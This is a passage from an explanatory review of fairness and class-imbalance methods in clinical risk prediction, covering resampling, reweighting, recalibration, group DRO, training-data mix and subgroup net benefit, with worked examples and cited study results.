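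Here A is a patient with the rare outcome, B is one of A's nearest neighbours with the same outcome (often one of the nearest five), and u is a random number between 0 and 1. If A is 62 with a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, B is 70 with 1.4, and u is 0.25, the new patient is 64 with 1.1. The same formula can create a patient who is a quarter male and three quarters female. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, warn that such unrealistic combinations can affect what a model learns.

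### Why outcome weights distort predicted risks

A model fitted with outcome weights learns from a population in which the outcome is much more common than it really is. If the weight is w₁ for patients with the outcome and w₀ for the others, the model's predictions approach:

predicted odds = true odds × (w₁ / w₀)

In the invented cohort, w₁ / w₀ is 10 / 0.526 = 19. A patient with a true risk of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, which the weighting raises to 1 to 1, so the model predicts a risk of 50%. A true risk of 1% becomes 16%, and 10% becomes 68%. The patients stay in the same order of predicted risk, so the AUROC doesn't change.

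Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, provide a clean example. They used logistic regression to predict which of 1,961 middle-aged and older people in Mexico had a slow walk, a weak grip or poor balance. Almost everything about the model's calibration changed when they added outcome weights:

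| | Without weights | With outcome weights |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Calibration intercept (0 is ideal) | 0.00 | +1.31 |
| Scaled Brier score (higher is better) | 0.125 | −0.220 |

A scaled Brier score below zero means the predictions were worse than giving everyone the average risk. The positive intercept means the model underestimated risk. In this sample, 78.7% of people had the outcome, so the weighting counted those without it more heavily and lowered the predicted risks. The formula predicts a shift of ln(0.787 / 0.213) = 1.31 in the log-odds, matching the observed shift.

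Andersen and colleagues tested random oversampling, random undersampling and SMOTE on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, each time making the groups with and without the outcome equal in size. The median AUROC fell by 0.002 to 0.01, and the Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. In a dataset of 45,431 people, 4% of whom had undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling left the AUROC of boosted trees at 0.83 but raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. AUROC clearly improved only in predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised it from 0.88 to 0.91 but also raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. They tested only full balancing, and milder ratios might do less damage.

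Outcome resampling can appear to help because it lowers the false negative rate at a fixed threshold. Andersen and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold of an ordinary model instead, which has much the same effect without changing the predicted risks. Resampling may have remained popular because researchers often ignore calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies and found that none reported a calibration measure.

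### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects a model's predicted risks using patients who were not in the training cohort. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the model's own log-odds as the only predictor:

corrected log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

For the weights in the invented cohort, a would be about −2.94 (−ln 19) and b about 1. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with a risk based on the observed rate among patients with similar scores, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower risk. Developers who know the exact weights can also subtract ln(w₁ / w₀) from the log-odds, without any new data.

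In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) compared ways to correct the predicted risks of random forests and boosted trees after resampling, using five public datasets. Liu measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted risk and observed rate. On a dataset with 70 patients without the outcome for each one with it, undersampling raised this error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes the increase largely to the small training sets that undersampling leaves, but the shift in odds alone would turn a risk of 1.4% into 50%. Platt scaling or isotonic regression reduced the error by up to 66% and lowered the AUROC by only 0.002. Subtracting the known shift in log-odds worked after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because synthetic patients change the distribution of the predictors as well as the frequency of the outcome.

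Andersen and colleagues describe a 2025 simulation study by Carriero and others in which standard recalibration could not fully correct the errors that resampling caused. Since resampling also rarely improves the AUROC, there is little reason to use it.

A single correction for all patients can leave errors for men and women that cancel in the total, as in the pooled model. Estimating a separate value of a for women avoids this but requires enough women with the outcome, which is difficult when women are rare in the data. With 200 women and a base rate of 10%, the standard error of a is about 0.24, so when the corrected risk is 10%, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 6.5% to 15%. In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022) recalibrated a mortality model separately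 for each group. The results were similar for most groups, but for several small ones, including patients under 30, the model identified fewer of the deaths.

Recalibration can also correct errors that come from adding patients from elsewhere. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive care patients from one hospital and added up to 1,000 from another, repeating this across 12 American hospitals. Increasing an ethnic group's share of the training data was not significantly related to the change in accuracy for that group. Accuracy was lower when the share of patients the model flagged was further from the share who had the outcome. Adding data and recalibrating together improved the groups' results most.

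### What Kamiran and Calders' weights do to a small group

Kamiran and Calders' weights change the base rate that the model learns for each group. Suppose a fifth of the patients belong to a minority with a base rate of 13.5%, and the majority has a base rate of 10%. The overall rate is 0.2 × 13.5% + 0.8 × 10% = 10.7%. In the minority, patients with the outcome get a weight of 0.107 / 0.135 = 0.79, and those without it get 0.893 / 0.865 = 1.03. Weighting the majority in the same way gives both groups a weighted base rate of 10.7%.

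Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, show that for a logistic regression that includes group membership, the weights shift every prediction in a group by:

shift in log-odds = logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | group)

Y = 1 means that the patient has the outcome. The shift is logit(0.107) − logit(0.135) = −2.12 + 1.86 = −0.26 for the minority and −2.12 + 2.20 = +0.08 for the majority. The overall rate is close to the majority's own rate, so the minority's predictions move much more. A minority patient with a true risk of 55% gets a prediction of about 48%, which is below a threshold of 50%. The identity holds in large samples when the model has the right form and is fitted without a penalty.

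For the women in the earlier example, the same formula gives a shift of −0.28. This lowers their prediction from 13% to 10.18%, exactly the pooled model's wrong prediction, so the weights cancel the benefit of adding sex to the model.

Ionescu and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 3,000 simulated datasets for each setting. Each dataset had 10,000 people, of whom 7,000 were used for training. The outcomes depended on three other predictors as well as group membership, and the recorded outcomes were always correct. The researchers flagged everyone with a predicted risk of 50% or more. These are the results for logistic regression when the minority was a fifth of the population and the majority's base rate was 10%:

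| Minority's base rate | Change in minority's false negative rate | Change in majority's false negative rate | Gap between them, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | +6.1 points | −2.1 points | 10.3 → 2.1 points |
| 7% | −11.2 points | +2.0 points | 15.8 → 2.6 points |

With the higher base rate, the minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, which is about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. This increase accounted for about three quarters of the narrowing of the gap, so the narrowing was largely levelling down. The majority's gain offset the minority's loss, and overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who checked only accuracy and the size of the gap would conclude that the weights had made the model fairer without any drawback.

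Five other types of model gave similar results, with the minority's false negative rate rising by 3.9 to 6.2 points. Reweighting created a gap of 4.3 points in the decision tree, which had almost none before.

For a minority with a lower base rate, the weights reduced missed cases by overestimating risk. Young adults usually have a lower base rate than older patients, so the weights would cause more false alarms for them. Raising the predictions is an improvement only if the records underestimate the group's risk. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors may diagnose less often in ethnic minorities because they screen them less. Higher predictions could then be closer to the true risk, but the size of the increase would depend on the recorded base rates, not on how many cases doctors missed.

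The simulated models had an AUROC of about 0.96, higher than that of most clinical models, and the threshold was far higher than the ones doctors use for many decisions. In practice, the number of additional missed cases would depend on how many patients have risks near the threshold. The direction of the shift depends only on the base rates.

### Minimising the worst group's error

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the group for which the model currently does worst:

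choose the model that minimises max (average loss in group 1, average loss in group 2, …)

One method raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss during training. The developers don't set the weights in advance, and the model doesn't need a new patient's group as an input.

In the example with men at 10% and women at 13%, a model that doesn't include sex would predict 13% for everyone. The women's log loss is higher than the men's at any shared prediction below 50%, so the method minimises the women's loss alone. The model would predict 282 cases too many among the 9,400 men, and at a threshold of 12% doctors would treat all the men. If the rare group has a low risk, the method can favour the common group instead. Even with perfect predictions, the log loss is 0.42 in a group where everyone has a risk of 15% and 0.10 where everyone has a risk of 2%, so a model for both would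 concentrate on the high-risk group.

Errors in recorded outcomes cause a similar problem. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that if one group's labels are much noisier, the model either overfits the noise or fails to reach the same loss in each group.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that the method can also fail with large neural networks. These can fit every training example perfectly, which makes the training loss close to zero in all groups and leaves nothing to minimise. With a standard penalty, ordinary training and group DRO both reached only 41.1% accuracy in the worst group of a celebrity photo dataset, although both were about 95% accurate on average. Group DRO worked once the researchers stopped the networks from fitting the data perfectly, with a much stronger penalty or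 by ending training early:

| Task | Smallest group | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 56 of 4,795 | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Hair colour | 1,387 of 162,770 | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Relation between sentences | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

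The table overstates the gain for birds, because ordinary training with the standard penalty reached 60.0% in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√(group size) to each group's loss, where C is a constant that developers tune. This gives extra priority to small groups, whose results usually drop more from training data to new data.

None of these tasks is medical, and the groups, such as blond men, combine a label with another feature. The clinical equivalent would be groups like "women with the outcome" and "women without it". Giving those groups different weights changes the base rate the model learns for women, so predicted risks would need recalibration, as they do after outcome weighting.

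### Double prioritised bias correction

Afrose and colleagues proposed copying only the patients who belong to both the rare group and the rare outcome class, for example patients under 30 who died. They call this double prioritised bias correction. For a given group, it works as follows:

1. Copy the group's patients with the rare outcome and add the copies to the training cohort. Repeat with more copies each time, up to 19, to create 20 versions of the cohort including the original.
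2. Train a model on each version. All other patients stay in the cohort.
3. Recalibrate each model with isotonic regression on a validation set that contains no copies, and choose a risk threshold that works well for all validation patients together.
4. Take the three models with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of patients with and without the outcome that a model classifies correctly. Of these, choose the one with the largest area under the precision-recall curve for the group.
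5. Use that model only for new patients from the same group.

The approach resembles a subgroup-specific model but still learns from all patients. Afrose and colleagues report that models trained only on one group's patients did worse than the pooled model on almost every measure.

They tested it on two American datasets. MIMIC-III contains intensive care records, and the task was to predict death in hospital for a cohort in which 13.5% of patients died. The training cohort had 14,681 records, 4% of them from patients under 30. SEER is a cancer registry, from which they predicted death within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis using 199,000 patients, 0.6% of them under 30. These are some of the false negative rates:

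| Group | Outcome | Original model | Double prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 90 or over | Death in hospital | 49% | 34% |
| Aged 40 to 49 | Death after breast cancer | 42% | 25% |
| Asian patients | Death after breast cancer | 38% | 22% |

The results for patients under 30 were less convincing. Only 9% of the original model's predictions of death in hospital were correct in this group, compared with 40% for all patients. Double prioritising found more of the deaths but lowered balanced accuracy, because the model wrongly flagged more survivors. Afrose and colleagues report that double prioritising found three times as many deaths in this group as the original model. In that comparison, however, the original model used a threshold chosen from the group's few validation patients, which had made its results worse.

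The method also depends on choosing the right outcome to copy. Nearly 60% of breast cancer patients aged 90 or over died within five years, so death was the common outcome in that group. The original model already found 91% of these deaths, and copying more deaths did not improve on this. In 16 of 24 comparisons across four prediction tasks, the model built for a group found a larger share of that group's rare outcomes than the original model or the models built for other groups.

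Much of the benefit may come from effectively lowering the group's threshold. If a model can recognise a group, training it on ten copies of each of the group's deaths multiplies its predicted odds of death for that group by ten, and recalibrating on all patients corrects this only partly when the group is small. More of the group's patients then exceed the shared threshold, which lowers the false negative rate but produces more false alarms, even if the model ranks patients no better. Afrose and colleagues tested separate thresholds without copying and found them insufficient, but they chose those thresholds to optimise other measures. A fairer test would set the models trained with and without copying to the same false negative rate in the group and compare their false alarms.

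Giving patients more weight works about as well as copying their records. When Afrose and colleagues multiplied the weight of the same patients by up to 20 instead of copying them, the false negative rate for ages 40 to 49 fell from 42% to 24%. Ordinary outcome weights, applied to every group, left the results for that age band almost unchanged. No later test of the method appears in PubMed or on the preprint server arXiv, so the evidence for it still comes only from the 2022 paper.

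### A comparison in opioid treatment

Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues compared Kamiran and Calders' weights with two other methods in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (September 2026). They used records of 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment with medicines for opioid addiction in the United States. Patients aged 55 or over accounted for 10.5% of the episodes, and those aged 18 to 24 for 9.8%. One task was to predict which patients would stay in treatment for more than 180 days.

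The other methods were:

- **Exponentiated gradient reduction**, which minimises the prediction error on the condition that gaps in error rates between groups stay below a set limit. It trains a series of models, adjusting the patients' weights each time, and the final prediction comes from a random choice among them. The same patient could therefore get a different answer on another occasion.
- **Group thresholds**, which leave the model unchanged and choose a different cut-off for each group.

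These are the results by age for boosted trees, the model with the highest AUROC (0.68). The gap is the largest difference between age groups in either the false positive rate or the share of patients who stayed that the model correctly identified:

| Method | Gap between age groups | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 points | 65.9% |
| Kamiran and Calders' weights | 4.5 points | 65.4% |
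| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 2.7 points | 65.4% |
| Group thresholds | 1.7 points | 61.4% |

Group thresholds nearly closed the gap, but a model predicting that nobody would stay would also be right 61.4% of the time. For a neural network, group thresholds reduced the age gap only from 48 to 45 points, probably because most of its predictions were close to 0 or 1. With all three methods, smaller gaps often came with higher error rates for at least one group. In some comparisons by race, group thresholds raised the false positive rate for both Black and White patients.

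Most of the original age gap probably reflects a real difference. Half of the patients aged 55 or over stayed for more than 180 days, compared with 35% of those aged 18 to 24, and the AUROC was similar across groups. By the formula from the simulation, Kamiran and Calders' weights lower older patients' log-odds of staying by 0.47, so someone with a 50% chance of staying would get a prediction of 39%. Clinics that used such predictions to decide who needs extra support would overestimate older patients' risk of leaving.

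## What a gain for the smaller group costs overall

A model's average error is the sum of each group's error multiplied by that group's share of the patients. When 94% of patients are men and 6% are women:

average error = 0.94 × men's error + 0.06 × women's error

In a group of 9,400 men and 600 women, one extra percentage point of error for men adds 94 mistakes. To compensate, the model would have to make 94 fewer mistakes in women, an improvement of 15.7 percentage points. If it was wrong about fewer than 94 women to begin with, no improvement for women could make up for the added mistakes in men.

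Each group's share of the overall result depends on the measure. The false negative rate covers only patients with the outcome, and the earlier example had 940 men and 78 women with it. A one-point rise in the men's rate therefore adds 9.4 missed cases, which cancels a fall of about 12 points in the women's rate.

The log loss and the Brier score are averages over patients, so they can be split by group in the same way. The AUROC cannot, as Rolf, Worledge and colleagues note in *Representation Matters* (2021), because it is an average over pairs of patients, and some pairs contain a man and a woman. In the example, 87% of the pairs are two men, 12.6% are a man and a woman, and 0.4% are two women. Raising the AUROC among women from 0.70 to 0.80 would add only 0.0004 to the overall AUROC if the ranking of men against women stayed the same.

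### When both groups can gain and when one must lose

Both groups can gain when the model receives information it lacked. For example, adding a sex term to the earlier pooled model corrects the predictions for both women and men. New predictors, recalibration within each group and extra patients from the same population can also help both groups. Adding ten trees fitted to local data improved the veterans' kidney model for both sexes in Michigan.

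When two groups must share something limited, such as a single prediction, one gains at the other's expense. Giving the sexes equal weight in that pooled model makes its predictions 1.5 points off for both, which is better for women but worse for men, and the average squared error more than quadruples. Training for the worst-served group, or replacing men with women in a cohort of fixed size, involves the same trade-off.

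Levelling down narrows the gap between groups by making predictions worse for the better-served group, without helping anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary lung cancer model that finds a smaller share of the cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Developers can flag more Black patients until the false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can close it only by flagging fewer white patients, so doctors miss more cancers in white patients and find no more in Black patients. Levelling down accounted for most of the narrowing in the November 2026 simulation of Kamiran and Calders' weights.

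Levelling down is common because many models have equal false negative rates for men and women, including one that flags nobody, and developers usually look for the most accurate of them. The changes that reduce accuracy least are to patients near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%. Flagging a woman with a risk of 48% adds 0.52 false alarms and finds 0.48 cases on average, a net increase of 0.04 mistakes. For a woman with a risk of 30%, the increase is 0.40. No longer flagging a man with a risk of 52% adds only 0.04 mistakes. The most accurate way to equalise the rates is therefore to flag somewhat more women and somewhat fewer men.

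The smaller group's threshold moves further because its mistakes count for less in the average. With a calibrated model and the 940 men and 78 women above, if the most accurate solution raises the men's threshold from 50% to 51.3%, it lowers the women's to about 38%. If the model initially served the women better, the same calculation would raise their threshold to about 72% and lower the men's only to 48.8%. Rare patients whom a model happens to serve well can therefore bear most of the harm from equalizing the groups.

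Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. The methods raised the target rate for one sex and lowered it for the other. The usual reports gave only the size of the gap, so they hid the decline. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite image recognition research by Zietlow and others, in which most fairness methods detected a smaller share of the true cases in every group.

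### Which patients to add to the training cohort

Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the make-up of the training cohort:

error in group g = σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

- **σ² n_g^(−p)** is the part that only patients from the group itself can reduce. n_g is their number, and p sets how fast the error falls as it grows.
- **τ² n^(−q)** is the part that any patient can reduce. n is the size of the whole cohort.
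- **δ** is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

Each group has its own σ, τ and δ. If each group has a separate model, τ is zero because other groups' data don't contribute. If group membership is irrelevant to the outcome and the model reflects this, σ is zero. A linear model with shared coefficients and a separate intercept for each sex falls between these two cases, since it needs data from women to estimate the women's intercept but can estimate the shared coefficients from both sexes.

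Rolf and colleagues then asked which mix minimises the average error when the cohort's total size is fixed. If p is the same for all groups, each group's best share of the cohort is proportional to:

(population share × σ²)^(1 / (p + 1))

If the groups are equally hard to learn, σ is the same for both and drops out. With p = 1, the best training shares are then proportional to the square roots of the population shares. If the population is 6% women and 94% men, the best training cohort is 20% women. With p = 0.5, the best cohort is 14% women.

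The reason is diminishing returns. In a cohort of 60 women and 940 men with p = 1, one more woman lowers the women's error by about 245 times as much as one more man lowers the men's. The women's error counts for only about a sixteenth as much in the average, so the additional woman is still worth almost 16 times as much as the additional man. The advantage shrinks as the number of women grows:

| Cohort of 1,000 | Women's error | Men's error | Average error |
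|---|---|---|---|
| 60 women, 940 men | 16.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 202 women, 798 men | 5.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 500 women, 500 men | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The figures show only the part of the error that depends on n_g, in thousandths of σ². Moving from the first row to the second reduces the average error by about a quarter but slightly increases the error for men. If developers can add 142 women without removing any men, the formula predicts that the error for men will not rise, and that it will fall if τ is above zero.

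Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas in 2021 on five datasets. The one medical dataset was a collection of skin images, which they split into patients aged 55 or over and younger patients. They trained neural networks to recognise malignant lesions, keeping the number of training images the same and varying the share from each age group. The overall error rose sharply when fewer than 20% of the images came from older patients. Between the extremes, the overall error hardly changed, while the errors for the two age groups could vary considerably. Developers may therefore be able to choose a mix that helps a poorly served group without raising the overall error much.

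On the skin images, collecting a well-chosen mix of groups helped more than correcting for a poor mix with either weighting or group DRO. Group DRO reduced individual groups' errors more than weighting did, and both methods helped most when one group was almost absent from the training data. On the three datasets without images, which covered book reviews, online courses and incomes, weighting made little difference to random forests and made a regression model worse.

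The formula was less reliable for planning new samples. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to a small pilot sample of book reviews and used it to choose the mix of groups for a larger one. The chosen mix reduced the worst group's error without raising the average error. But when the new sample was eight times as large as the pilot, the recommended share for one group ranged from almost 0% to 82% over ten repetitions. More data did not always help. Nearly half of the full set of skin images came from one study that had only benign lesions, and leaving that study out raised the AUROC on the other images from 0.890 to 0.905.

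Later research has found that the effect of a group's share of the training data varies widely. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a random sample from each of four datasets, then continued training them on 11 mixes, ranging from none of a group to only that group. In chest X-rays, a network trained to recognise fluid around the lungs was as accurate for older patients when the further training included none of them as when it included only them. In skin images, accuracy for one source of images was almost 10% lower when the further training left that source out. The initial samples had included some of every group, so the chest X-ray result does not show that a model trained without any older patients would be as accurate for them.

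Alloula and colleagues found that neither a group's rarity in the initial data nor poor initial performance reliably predicted whether the group would benefit from more data. They also found that fits of the power-law formula were unstable. Their explanation is that the mix of groups in the training data hardly matters unless the network represents the groups very differently internally. Developers can measure how much these representations overlap before they collect more data.

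Pan, Wang and colleagues reached a compatible result in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (November 2026). They calculated the accuracy of an idealised classifier for 117,649 training mixes of four groups, each defined by an outcome and one other characteristic. Equal groups gave an accuracy of 0.921, and a tenth of the mixes reached at least 0.918. They also derived which group to enlarge next from how easily the model can tell the groups and outcomes apart, which avoids training many pilot models. They weighted every group equally and measured accuracy, so their best mixes are not necessarily best for the average patient or for calibration.

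### Fairness goals in a model for statin decisions

In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested fairness methods by the expected results of treatment decisions, because error rates do not show whether patients are better off when doctors act on a model. They used insurance claims for 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75 who had no cardiovascular disease and had not taken statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The models predicted whether a person would have a heart attack, stroke or fatal heart disease within ten years.

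The plain pooled model competed with several alternatives:

- separate models for each group
- a penalty during training for differences between groups in AUROC or log loss
- group DRO, using either of the same two measures
- a penalty for differences between groups in false negative and false positive rates, a goal known as equalised odds

To value treatment decisions, the researchers assumed that statins reduce everyone's risk by 27.5% in relative terms, and that doctors treat patients whose risk is above 7.5% or, in a second analysis, 20%. They then took the number of events prevented and subtracted the harms of treatment that those thresholds imply.

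The pooled model usually had the highest AUROC in every group defined by sex and ethnicity. Separate models came close in the larger groups, but models trained with penalties on AUROC or log loss, or with group DRO, typically did substantially worse. Some alternatives were better calibrated than the pooled model and so produced slightly better decisions for some groups. Once the researchers adjusted each model's thresholds for its calibration errors, no method gave any group a greater benefit than the pooled model.

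Strengthening the equalised odds penalty made the error rates nearly equal across ethnic groups but lowered the AUROC in every group, which is known as levelling down. With a strong penalty, the predicted risks bunched around the average, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. The benefit of treatment also fell in every group. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the loss but made the error rates unequal again.

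This is strong evidence against adding such penalties when every group is large. It is less informative about rare groups, because 56% of the patients were women and even the smallest combination of sex and ethnicity had 77,098 patients. Pfohl and colleagues did not compare age groups. Their conclusion also holds only if the claims data record disease equally well in every group and doctors can treat everyone above the threshold.

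### Subgroup net benefit

Net benefit counts the cases that a model finds and subtracts its false alarms, each multiplied by a factor that reflects the treatment threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives − t/(1 − t) × false positives) / number of patients

At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel one true case in the calculation of net benefit. Net benefit works well for comparing models within one group, but comparing it between groups can mislead. If doctors treat nobody, net benefit is zero in every group, even though a group with a higher base rate suffers more.

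*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* adds two terms to correct this:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents. Researchers can estimate it from the relative risk reduction in trials. The group's value is 1 if the outcome burdens no one in the group, and 0 if everyone has the outcome and nobody is treated.

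Suppose that 13% of women and 10% of men will have the outcome, treatment prevents a fifth of cases (λ = 0.2), and the threshold is 10%. The model ranks women less well than men. The table gives true and false positives per 1,000 people of each sex, and the subgroup net benefit per 10,000:

| Policy | Women, true / false positives | Men, true / false positives | False negative rate, women / men | Subgroup net benefit, women / men |
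|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100% / 100% | 8,700 / 9,000 |
| Model, 10% threshold | 78 / 162 | 80 / 270 | 40% / 20% | 8,820 / 9,100 |
| Raise the men's threshold | 78 / 162 | 60 / 135 | 40% / 40% | 8,820 / 9,090 |
| Lower the women's threshold | 104 / 468 | 80 / 270 | 20% / 20% | 8,804 / 9,100 |
| Add a useful predictor for women | 95 / 198 | 80 / 270 | 27% / 20% | 8,846 / 9,100 |

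For the women in the second row, net benefit is (78 − 162/9) / 1,000 = 0.060, so subgroup net benefit is 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.060 = 0.882. Raising the men's threshold equalises the false negative rates without helping anyone. Lowering the women's threshold also equalises them, but it makes women slightly worse off because most of the additional women treated have risks below the level at which treatment is worthwhile. The new predictor is the only change that benefits women, although it leaves a gap in the false negative rates.

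The method's developers applied it to a diabetes model with 477,558 participants in the UK Biobank, of whom 94.3% were white and 2.1% were Asian. If nobody received preventive care, the subgroup net benefit per 10,000 would be 9,801 for white and 9,380 for Asian participants. A model that included ethnicity raised these figures to 9,808 and 9,435, so both groups gained and the gap narrowed. Leaving ethnicity out reduced the Asian participants' benefit by 32 per 10,000 because the model underestimated their risk. Giving the programme to a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, but only by harming both groups.

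When there is enough treatment for everyone above the threshold, giving each group its best model maximises both the overall benefit and that of the worst-off group. When capacity is limited, these two goals conflict. In a lung cancer example where at most 3% of people could be screened, changing the thresholds lowered the overall benefit by 0.8 per 10,000 but raised the benefit for the most deprived fifth of the population by 4.2.

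Benefits are harder to add up when treatment works better in one group. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, examined SCORE2, a European model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, at a threshold of 3%. Compared with treating everyone, using the model changed net benefit by −0.0016 in men and +0.0035 in women, so it was better on average. But cholesterol-lowering drugs cut risk by 28% in men and 15% in women, so treating a case gave almost twice as much benefit in a man as in a woman. The model was still better after accounting for this difference. If the drugs cut women's risk by only 12%, treating everyone would be better, even though the model would still have the higher average net benefit.

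Wang and colleagues chose the 3% threshold for illustration and suspect that poor calibration caused the loss in men, which recalibration would remove. They recommend checking net benefit in each group when treatment effects may differ. Vickers and others have advised starting with the whole population because subgroup data are often sparse.

### Should equal performance be the goal?

The case for closing gaps focuses on patients who are ill. In the example, the model misses 40% of the women with the outcome and 20% of the men. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) defends equal error rates using the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. On this view, the model should be similarly likely to identify people with similar medical needs, whatever group they belong to. Comparing error rates also reveals neglect that a good overall average can hide, and Mittelstadt and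 colleagues accept such comparisons as a warning sign.

The main objection is that equalizing error rates can require treating people with the same risk differently. After the men's threshold rises in the example, a man with a 12% risk may go untreated while a woman with the same risk is treated. Pfohl and colleagues want each group to have a model that is well calibrated and predicts as well as possible, even if error rates differ. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* raises another objection, that levelling down may violate doctors' duty not to harm patients.

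A gap between groups can also remain when no better model is possible. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, compared six ways groups can differ, including their mix of predictor values, how common the disease is and how it presents. The best possible model that includes group membership is guaranteed to be equally calibrated across groups in all six cases, but is not guaranteed to have equal error rates in any of them. If the model leaves out group membership, equal error rates are guaranteed only when the disease presents identically in both groups and differs only in frequency. A gap in error rates is therefore a reason to look for a cause, but it does not prove that the model is unfair.

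Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones, such as requiring a model to find at least 80% of cases in every group. This avoids levelling down, because developers have no reason to worsen results for a group already above the minimum, but it can still harm the group it is meant to help. In the table, finding 80% of the women's cases means lowering their threshold, which reduces their subgroup net benefit from 8,820 to 8,804. Supporters of a minimum could reply that missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm, but the threshold is already supposed to reflect that judgement. If it doesn't, doctors should choose a lower threshold for men as well.

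The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the recorded outcomes are right. Lowering the women's threshold flagged 332 more women per 1,000, of whom 26 (7.8%) had a recorded outcome. If doctors had recorded only three quarters of the cases among these women, the true rate would be 10.4%, just above the treatment threshold. The lower threshold would then benefit women, even though every calculation based on the records would show a loss.
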